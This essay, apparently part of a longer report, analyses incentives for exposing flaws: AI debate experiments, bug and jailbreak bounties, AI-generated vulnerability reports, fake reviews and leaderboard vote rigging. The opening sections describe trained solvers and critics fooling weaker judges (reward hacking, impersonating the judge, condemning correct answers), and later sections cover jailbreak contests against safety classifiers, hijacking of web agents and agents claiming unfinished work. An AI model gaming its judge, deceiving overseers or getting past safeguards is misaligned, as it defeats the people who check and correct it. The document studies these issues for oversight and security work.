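Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. Wang tested a version of this claim, mostly with judges at least as large as the model in training, and found that the judge's quality predicted hacking better than the gap in ability did. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69). Two planned comparisons went against the idea that the gap sets the speed of hacking, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that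 of the judge's quality. Which explanation is right affects how often a developer needs a new judge, because a gap will open again with every new model, while a good enough judge might last for several.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver and critic were copies of the same mid-sized Qwen model, and their weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's answers to new mathematics problems improved more than when it trained with that judge alone, but the judge rejected more and more right answers.

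The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it had found a mistake. When the format gave it two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and condemned it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

The invented judges in the table show how both things can happen at once. The judge fooled by the critic accepts 29% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, so the solver still gets far more reward by being right. The judge fooled by the solver accepts 99% and 90%, so the solver has little reason to get the answer right. A harsh judge can therefore be better than a gullible one for training, though both are poor for someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is right.

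Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the tasks. The Qwen model had almost mastered its problems before training, and the judging was nearly as easy. They think this is why Wells and colleagues held the model back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so there was room to improve in both roles.

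Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, which rewarded their critic only for attacking and let it speak last. But the critic in the main DeepMind experiment had the same two advantages, so they can't by themselves explain the difference. The word limit seems a likelier reason, because the DeepMind critic also came to dominate the game when there was no limit. No experiment has yet changed the task and the word limit separately.

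One fix would be to penalize the critic when the solver can show that an objection is false. *RLAC* (2025), a training method for open-ended writing tasks, goes further by using an outside validator. The critic names a requirement that the answer may fail to meet, and the validator checks whether the answer meets it before either model gets its reward. A false objection then earns the critic nothing, however well the critic argues, but this works only for objections that the validator can check.

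### Whether the critic needs training

Training two models against each other is expensive and unstable, so it is useful to know whether an untrained critic is good enough. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting from samples. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. They simulated training the solver by choosing the solution the judge scored highest out of ten, and training the critic by choosing the most damaging critique out of ten.

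Without a critic, selecting the judge's favourite solutions to programming problems reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on these problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

The effect varied by question. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the better critics worked out an input on which the program failed. On one question none of them could find such an input, and selecting the most damaging critique made things worse. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

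This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, who found that a critic they did not train was no better than having none. The results may differ because selecting among answers to a single question can't teach a solver a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A critic that never learns might be unable to counter it. But the selection experiment used only 28 questions in its main analysis, and the DeepMind runs were preliminary, so neither result is conclusive.

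Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers. They did not train any models. Their critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and they compared this setup with a form of consultancy in which the solver chose its own answer and defended it unopposed. They reported that the critic helped in three of five model pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. It did not make the judge reject many more right answers.

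In the successful pairings, but not in the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts from one failed pairing and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It had started summarizing the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

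In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky et al.) added mathematics problems. Each score below is the average of how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Solution and defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 77 | 91 |
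| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 62 | 62 | 77 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64 | 54 | 69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75 | 68 | 75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 73 | 74 | 74 |

Debate clearly beats the one-sided defence in five of the eight rows, by the researchers' count. It clearly beats having the judge read only the solution in four. In mathematics, the solver's defence of its own answer misled all three judges, so part of debate's apparent benefit there comes from an unusually weak baseline.

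Even the successful judges may have been following the critic rather than weighing its arguments. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing identified 88% of cases (its recall) when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from the judge accepting a better classifier's verdicts without scrutiny.

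One reader objected that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers accepted that their game isn't adversarial. Their results show how much an honest second opinion helps, but not what happens when the critic has a reason to mislead.

### Strengthened, or slower to decay

Kenton and colleagues report that the judge kept its accuracy for longer, not that it became more accurate. They also found that the weakened judge, with a critic and a rebuttal, lost accuracy at about the same rate as the standard judge with a critic. The standard judge was therefore losing accuracy too, and the critic appears only to have slowed the loss.

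The judge may have improved in ways the MCC doesn't show. As the solver gets better, its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and a judge that keeps a steady score on harder cases has in a sense improved. The researchers could check this by having critics from early and late in training attack the same set of solutions, then comparing the judge's verdicts with the true answers. They did match solvers and critics from different stages of training, but to see which won more often.

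An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges of debates about reading-comprehension questions became more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. According to Kenton and colleagues, those debaters were assigned the answers they defended, and one debater in every debate had to defend a wrong answer. In the DeepMind game, by contrast, the solver chooses its own answer and increasingly chooses the right one.

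This may be why the benefit stops where it does. In Hanson and Oprea's market, manipulators improve the price by making it worthwhile for someone to do more research. In the DeepMind game, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the total at stake doesn't grow when the solver cheats. The critic can make true objections when the solver makes mistakes, but as mistakes become rarer, more of its reward has to come from persuading the judge that right answers are wrong. Truebit's checkers had a similar problem when fraud disappeared, but they could stop checking, whereas a critic in training keeps learning from whatever objections still win votes.

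## Bounties for breaking AI systems and software

The critic in the DeepMind experiment could earn its reward by misleading the judge. With a bounty, an organisation promises money to outsiders who break into its software, or who make its AI model do something it should refuse, and who then explain how they did it. This is harder to fake, because the outsider has to hand over a working attack that the organisation's engineers can repeat.

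A bounty hunter does much the same work as a criminal until the attack succeeds. The bounty gives her a reason to report the attack instead of using it, usually in private so that engineers can repair the flaw before anyone else learns of it. Worse flaws earn larger bounties. For example, GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, pays members of the public $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one.

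Together, the bounty hunters' searches produce an estimate of how secure the system is. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, but a lack of reports is harder to interpret.

### What an unclaimed prize is worth as evidence

Let p be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, and d the chance that searchers would find and report the flaw if it were there. If nobody reports one, the chance of a flaw falls to

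p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a flaw before anyone looks. If searchers would find and report an existing flaw 80% of the time, an unclaimed prize lowers that chance to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. If they would do so only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. If nobody looks, it stays at 50%. An outsider sees the same unclaimed prize in all three cases, but it is stronger evidence against a flaw when the prize has attracted more effort.

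That effort depends on the size of the prize and how likely hunters think a flaw is. Suppose 200 hours of skilled work would find a flaw half the time if one exists, and hunters won't do that work for an average return below $3,000.

| Hours already spent without success | Chance of a flaw | Average return on the next 200 hours, $20,000 prize | The same, $40,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
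| 200 | 33% | $3,333 | $6,667 |
| 400 | 20% | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 600 | 11% | $1,111 | $2,222 |

With the smaller prize, hunters give up after 400 hours and the chance of a flaw stays at 20%. With the larger one they work 200 hours more, which lowers it to 11%. In general, the search stops once the chance of a flaw is below

cost of a search / (chance that the search finds the flaw × prize)

which is 30% for the smaller prize and 15% for the larger. Leaving the prize on offer for another year makes no difference if everyone has stopped looking. Halving the cost of a search has the same effect as doubling the prize, so cheap AI tools can make silence more informative.

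The organisation that sets a prize is often the one that most wants it to go unclaimed. It can offer a small sum for a very difficult feat, wait a week and advertise that nobody won. Anyone relying on an unclaimed prize as evidence of security therefore needs to know how many skilled people tried, for how long, and what they had to do to win.

Duplicate reports can also help to estimate how many flaws remain, by the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose one hunter reports 20 flaws and a second, working separately, reports 15, ten of which the first had already found. The second hunter found half of the flaws the first reported, so her 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, and the total is near 30. Together the two have reported 25 different flaws, which leaves about five.

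This calculation goes wrong if both hunters use the same tools, because they will find and miss the same flaws. That is now a practical problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) describes very detailed duplicates among the AI-assisted reports sent to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose development he leads.

### Prizes for breaking AI models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has offered both a private and a public prize for breaking the same kind of safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. VentureBeat reports that in the private test, nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours over two months trying to win $15,000. The prize required a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail,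 and nobody found one.

A single $15,000 prize comes to $5 for each hour of that effort, or less if there was a chance that nobody would win. That is low pay for skilled workers, although people also enter such contests for fun and credit, so they may have worked harder than the money justified.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap, but would not have won the prize. In the formula, p and d covered only universal jailbreaks, so the unclaimed prize was not evidence that partial jailbreaks didn't exist.

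The public challenge in February 2025 had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass every level with a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to pass them all with several different jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model in eight days. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, more than the $30,000 it had advertised.

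Anthropic changed the system after the private test, so the later result does not necessarily mean that the test gave false reassurance. According to BGR, the first version was expensive to run and refused too many harmless questions. The Decoder describes a system that wrongly flagged only an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added 23.7% to the computing cost. A filter that refuses almost anything suspicious is easier to defend, so the lack of reported breaks may have been good evidence about the version that people had attacked, but it was weak evidence about a more permissive one.

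HackerOne describes Anthropic's response only in general terms, saying that the winning entries showed the company which parts of its defences to re-examine and that the failed attempts helped confirm that other parts worked. Outsiders can't tell from this account how much harder the same attacks became.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs a permanent venue for such contests called the Arena. When it opened in September 2024, contestants broke some models within minutes. They needed many hours to break the better-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but usually succeeded within about a day. Measuring the time to the first break gives more information than recording only whether somebody wins a prize, because it can rank models that all fail.

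*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest relaunched in October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In simulated environments, contestants try to take control of AI agents that browse the web and act on a user's behalf. The company released new scenarios each week until 2 November. A person must supervise every AI agent that a contestant uses, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour.

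Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024. He also said fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them, because the work has become more technical. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but he thinks the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them.

If new models take a week to break and older ones took a day, the defences may have improved or the best attackers may have left, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. Gray Swan could check by giving today's contestants a model from 2024 along with the new ones. If they still broke the old model within a day, better defences would explain the longer times for new models.

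OpenAI used to exclude this kind of testing from its bounties. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its 2023 explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can correct a faulty line of code and test the correction, but a developer who blocks one way of misusing a model may leave many similar ways open. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks of abuse that don't count as security flaws.

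In November OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one $100,000. Bonuses for clear reports and for a hunter's past record can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also paid the difference to people who had received less in the previous 30 days, so hunters who had reported promptly didn't lose money.

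Higher rewards should attract more searching, which would make silence about OpenAI's products better evidence. They also attract people who haven't found anything.

### Worthless reports

A hunter who invents a flaw loses almost nothing if reviewers reject her report, and she might be paid if they accept it. If a report costs $1 to produce with AI and the reward is $5,000, it is worth filing even with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. At that success rate and half an hour per report, reviewers would spend 2,500 hours for each reward they paid. In the dam market, the corrector made money from the builder's failed attempt, but a rejected report leaves no money for the reviewer.

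Fake reports also make the security estimate less accurate, whereas attacks on the system itself make it more accurate. A flaw counts as reported only if reviewers recognise it, so their mistakes reduce d. Suppose searchers would find and report a flaw 80% of the time, but overworked reviewers dismiss half of all genuine reports. Then d is 40%, and if no flaw is reported, the chance that one exists falls from 50% to only 38%, instead of 17%.

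curl went through this in 2025. Stenberg tried several remedies, which LWN, a news site about free software, describes. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

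The worthless reports then nearly disappeared, but the total number rose. By April, curl was getting reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

Stenberg attributes the improvement to better tools rather than to the end of the reward. When a reader on social media asked what curl had changed, he replied, under the name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI tools had become good enough to find real problems at around the time the reward ended, so curl's own figures can't separate the two effects.

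Google's experience suggests that the money still matters. Its programme for flaws in its own open-source software offered between $100 and $31,337, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, says that Google warned in March of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about imaginary bugs. From 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, explaining that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid. Google's bug hunters had access to better tools too, so better tools can't be the whole reason that curl's worthless reports stopped.

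The comparison is loose, though, because Google and curl may define invalid reports differently. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that described no bug at all, and one that, if followed, would have introduced the weakness it warned about. A strict reviewer could call 40 of the 45 reports (89%) invalid, yet 41 identified something worth fixing. Google's rejected reports may also include many that identified ordinary bugs.

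The freeze is narrower than some headlines suggested. Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google may still accept some of these flaws through its cloud programme and has promised an update in early 2027. Supply-chain reports are unaffected. Google is not abandoning bounties. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. Google now asks for short reports with concrete proof of the bug.

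Proof makes it much harder to pass off an imaginary bug as real, but it doesn't show that a bug is dangerous. Anthropic's 45 reports came with reproducers (instructions or code that trigger the problem), and most of the problems were real but harmless. Stenberg says many new reports describe bugs that depend on odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

### Deposits, reputation and invitations

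A deposit changes the hunter's calculation directly. If she forfeits D when reviewers reject her report, and a report costs c to produce, then filing for a reward of B pays only if her chance of success is above

(c + D) / (B + D)

If a report costs $1, the reward is $5,000 and the deposit is $50, that is 1%. Reviewers would read at most about 100 reports for each reward instead of 5,000, cutting their reading time from 2,500 hours to 50.

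The same deposit discourages useful reports of small flaws. For GitHub's $250 reward the threshold is 17%, but curl accepted only 11% of Anthropic's reports as vulnerabilities. A hunter with that record would lose an average of about $18 per report and stop sending them, so the project would not learn about the ordinary bugs. Returning the deposit whenever a report identifies a real bug would solve this. The hunter would then have lost the deposit on only four of the 45 reports and made an average of about $22 per report.

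A deposit also gives the organisation more financial incentive to reject reports. It already saves the reward when it calls a flaw harmless, and it would then keep the deposit too. In the terms of the five questions, an interested party controls settlement. An independent referee would help, if disputes were rare enough to make one affordable.

Software has a partial version of this safeguard. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the curl project can't just ignore minor vulnerabilities. If it refuses to give one an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, the finder can appeal and somebody else will issue the entry, though the finder isn't paid for it.

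A hunter's reputation can deter bad reports as a deposit would, without requiring cash. GitHub's new rules, in force since 27 July 2026, require a minimum score on HackerOne, the platform that handles its reports. The score is based on a hunter's record, and someone without the minimum gets up to four initial submissions. A bad report therefore hurts a regular hunter, but matters little to a person who can open another account. With 50 accounts, that person could send 200 reports. The limit works only if HackerOne can make new identities hard to create or spot people who use several.

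GitHub also moved its best rewards to a permanent invitation-only tier. A hunter qualifies by meeting any one of the four requirements in the last column.

| Severity of the flaw | Public reward | Reward for invited hunters | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

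GitHub says it wants hunters to earn more "by submitting better" rather than by submitting more, but its entry rules partly work against this. Hunters can qualify with seven low-severity flaws, worth $1,750 at public rates, while each of the other routes takes findings worth $8,000 or $10,000. For a hunter with cheap AI tools, collecting small flaws may be the easiest route.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that public rewards fell by at least half at every level. A critical flaw used to pay $20,000 to more than $30,000. By the earlier formula, outsiders stop looking once the chance of a flaw falls to a certain level, and halving the prize doubles that level. A lack of public reports is now weaker evidence that GitHub is secure, though a lack of reports from the invited hunters may be stronger evidence, since they get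 faster answers and high rewards.

Whether GitHub should reserve its higher rates for invited researchers depends on who finds the worst flaws. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. An invitation list based on professional credentials would probably have excluded the lawyer. GitHub bases its list on results, so such a person could still qualify, but would earn a third of the invited rate or less for their first piece of work.

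Gray Swan uses invitations for a different purpose. Its private contests sometimes involve models without their usual safeguards, so it vets participants and makes them sign confidentiality agreements. A developer can't sensibly open such a test to everyone, even if a larger crowd would find more flaws.

Of the three remedies, reputation with a few free attempts seems the best default for a public programme. It lets newcomers take part, and students don't have to risk money on a company's ruling. Refundable deposits are worth trying where fake accounts are the main problem and an independent party can decide disputes.

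### Other buyers

A hunter who finds a serious flaw can also sell it to criminals who want to use it or to brokers who supply governments. These buyers want the flaw to stay secret, so the organisation doesn't learn about it and its system looks as secure as before.

The highest bounties are for the flaws such buyers would want most. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, Google's top reward is for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone and its security chip without any action by the owner, and keeps control afterwards. The same attack without lasting control earns up to $750,000. OpenAI's maximum is about a ninth of Google's. A bounty doesn't have to match a criminal's offer, because selling to the maker is legal and the hunter can take public credit, but a large enough difference will tempt some people.

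Rival buyers have little interest in minor flaws, so the flaws they keep out of the reports are mostly the worst ones. Silence is therefore least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose again that searchers would find a flaw 80% of the time. If a quarter of those discoveries go only to another buyer and reviewers dismiss half of the rest, d falls to 30% and the chance of a flaw after silence is 41%. More searchers would help, because a second finder may report what the first one sold.

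A long record without serious flaws can also end suddenly when the tools improve. In May 2026, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that curl's most recent high-severity flaw dated from October 2023, although at the time of writing bug hunters were sending more than one report a day. By mid-November, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (14 November 2026) mentioned a recent high-severity flaw that Anthropic had found. Unless it was in new code, all the earlier searchers had missed it or kept quiet. curl offered no reward for it, so prizes are not the only reason people look for flaws.

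### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A report improves the estimate of a system's security as soon as reviewers confirm it, but the system becomes safer only when somebody fixes the flaw and users install the new version. For each report, Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, write a public notice and correspond with the finder. The hunter's share of the work has shrunk, because building a demonstration of the flaw used to be difficult and now takes, in Stenberg's words, "just a prompt or two".

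By May 2026, curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026 records 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl had received over two months in 2024. The project soon had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record, and by mid-November it had 18.

In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August while its maintainers took a break, except from customers with support contracts. For users without those contracts, the absence of new reports during those weeks was no evidence that curl was secure, because a flaw had almost no chance of being reported to the project. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers could keep looking for flaws in the meantime.

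Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess them and check the repairs. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so he keeps high-severity and critical flaws private. He thinks there is little risk of someone posting a severe flaw by mistake, because bug hunters almost never understate how serious their findings are.

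The public process may also attract more people who find mistakes. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a group of vulnerabilities and fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and for gaps in the fixes. If they do this before a release instead of after, the first fix is more likely to be complete.

A backlog can form quickly even when the findings are mostly minor. Anthropic's 45 reports arrived on 5 November. Thirteen days later, the maintainers had given a verdict on all of them and dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, leaving 11 open. They had not yet examined another 23 ordinary bugs from the same scan. Some of the patches that came with the reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix.

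curl had asked for this scan, and Stenberg now says the project may reconsider if the findings stay so trivial. A maintainer who spends an afternoon on a harmless bug has less time for a dangerous one. Even a supply of entirely honest reports can therefore leave users less safe if it is large enough and the reviewers can't tell in advance which ones matter.

Paying people to fix bugs would address the shortage more directly than paying them to find more. Google has referred bug hunters from its frozen programme to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source projects, though someone still has to review the patches. Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can hire more developers. He doesn't expect much to change, even though curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

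## Product reviews, AI leaderboards and Community Notes

Bounties pay people to find out what is wrong, but most public ratings are unpaid. People rate a hotel, an AI model or a fact-check for their own reasons, and a website combines their ratings into a single score, often the average.

Take a kettle that deserves 3.5 stars and has 20 honest reviews with exactly that average. The seller adds ten false five-star reviews, which raise the average to 4.0. Further honest reviews only dilute the false ones. With n honest reviews averaging 3.5, the score is still too high by

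10 × 1.5 / (n + 10)

stars. It takes 140 honest reviews to shrink the error to a tenth of a star. Six one-star reviews would bring the average back to 3.5 at once, but their authors would have to lie about the kettle. And whichever they choose, they earn nothing. Unlike the corrector in the dam market, a reviewer gets the same reward for correcting a bad score as for confirming a good one.

### Fake hotel and product reviews

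Fake reviews imitate real ones, so they are hard to count. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, got around this by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A fake review therefore cost the price of a room on Expedia but very little on TripAdvisor, and freelancers were advertising hotel reviews for $5 each.

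The researchers expected independent hotels with small owners to fake the most reviews, because a company with many hotels has a bigger reputation to lose. The ratings fit this expectation, and the researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to one of these independents had an estimated six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. The average hotel had 120 reviews. The estimates assume that the two sites' users have similar tastes in hotels. If TripAdvisor users simply preferred independent hotels, that would produce some of the same pattern.

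Fake one-star reviews from a neighbouring competitor can offset an owner's fake five-star reviews. If 120 honest reviews average 3.8 stars, adding seven fake five-star reviews raises the average to 3.87, while adding six fake one-star reviews lowers it to 3.67. Adding both leaves it at 3.74. But the competitor gains from a lower score whether the current one is too high, too low or exactly right, so it isn't trying to correct the score.

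Fake reviews could help customers if the best sellers bought the most. Mayzlin and colleagues describe a model by Dellarocas (2006) in which this can happen. If an excellent hotel uses fake reviews to raise its rating from 4.2 to 4.5 stars and a mediocre one goes from 3.8 to 3.9, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6 stars, and guests can tell the hotels apart more easily. In a model Mayzlin published the same year, worse sellers fake more, so the gap shrinks and customers choose badly.

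Field evidence favours the second model. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) summarises two studies. Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the reviews that Yelp filtered out as a stand-in for fakes and found that restaurants with weak reputations were more likely to post fake praise. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews, and later reviews suggested that most of these products were low quality.

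The bought reviews raised sales, but they raised ratings only temporarily. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but this took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had profited.

Disappointed customers probably did some of the correcting too, so fake reviews could make a score more accurate by attracting buyers who then leave honest reviews. If individual honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, chance alone would typically put the average of a kettle's 20 honest reviews off by about 0.27 stars. If ten fakes attract enough buyers to add 60 honest reviews, the typical error falls to about 0.21 stars, even with the fakes still there. But those customers had to buy the kettle to learn what it was like, and they did so when its score was least accurate. The result also depends on how many reviews the kettle would have collected without the fakes.

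Readers can learn to discount high scores, but this doesn't restore the lost information. *Suspicious Perfection* models a market in which sellers can buy favourable reviews and earn a bonus for high ratings, and buyers fully understand this. A larger bonus can still make the ratings less informative, in the strong sense that a buyer would do no better with the new ratings than with the old ones, whatever she is trying to decide. Shoppers who expect manipulation can only trust the score less, whereas traders who expect it can bet against it.

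### Votes on AI models

Arena, previously called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. It is unrelated to Gray Swan's contest venue of the same name. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may vote as often as they like, and the company makes its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

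The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score Q. On the scale that chess ratings use, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((Q_B − Q_A) / 400))

A model that leads another by ten points wins 51.4% of the time against it. If a model has that win rate over 20,000 votes, another 700 winning votes would raise the rate to 53.0%, equivalent to a lead of 21 points. A small number of votes can therefore reorder the best models when they are nearly level.

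*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many votes that would take, using about 1.7 million past votes in an offline copy of the leaderboard. The simulated attacker could usually recognise one model's answers and voted for that model whenever it appeared. With 129 models and two in each chat, a given model appeared in only about one chat in 65, so most of the attacker's chats didn't include it. The last column uses the researchers' estimate that an attacker would pay about $2.20 per chat if the leaderboard rejected repeated prompts.

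| Change in rank | Votes needed | Chats needed | Cost if every chat needs a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $53,000 |

The researchers put the cost at about $440 if there were no defences, with nearly all of it going to preparation. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, including bot detection, and its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), which used a similar set of past votes, found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank.

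Rankings this close are fragile even when everyone is honest. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changes the top model on most platforms. In historical basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. So an estimate of a few hundred votes partly reflects how close the leading models are. Someone who gains first place this way may mislead people about the order of two models that are almost equally good.

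An old version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed statistical checks and optional logins only as plans. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records what the company has done since. In July 2025 it limited how often the most repeated prompts could count, which removed about 10% of all votes. It also strengthened its filter for conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity, which caught less than 4%. In September 2025 it began discarding votes from users whose voting was statistically anomalous.

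A January 2026 update applied the filters more consistently, and the rankings hardly changed. Either the earlier version had missed few false votes, or the filters still miss them. No one can tell which from the rankings alone, because Arena has no known correct order to compare them with.

Developers can also get a model ranked higher than it deserves without any false votes. They may test several unreleased versions on Arena under code names and then release the one that scored best. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best score will be about 8 points too high on average, through luck alone. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a score, and labels scores from pre-release testing "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. Choosing the best early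 score doesn't bias the new votes, so this addresses the problem fairly directly.

Another policy makes rigging easier. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the company shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. If a leading model appeared in one chat out of ten instead of one in 65, an attacker could cast 3,127 votes for it in about 31,000 chats instead of 206,000.

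Most of the proposed defences raise the attacker's costs. If Arena allowed 100 chats per account, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts to move a model from fifth place to first. The attacker would pay the sellers of those accounts and the services that solve "prove you are human" puzzles. Someone manipulating a market also pays to hold up a false price, but that money goes to the people who correct it.

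These rankings increasingly serve as oversight signals. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how often they take unauthorised actions, claim to have finished work they haven't, or show other signs of unreliability in real sessions. The index doesn't use votes for a favourite answer in the same way a popularity ranking does, but a company choosing an agent may rely on the index more heavily.

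### How Community Notes discounts one-sided support

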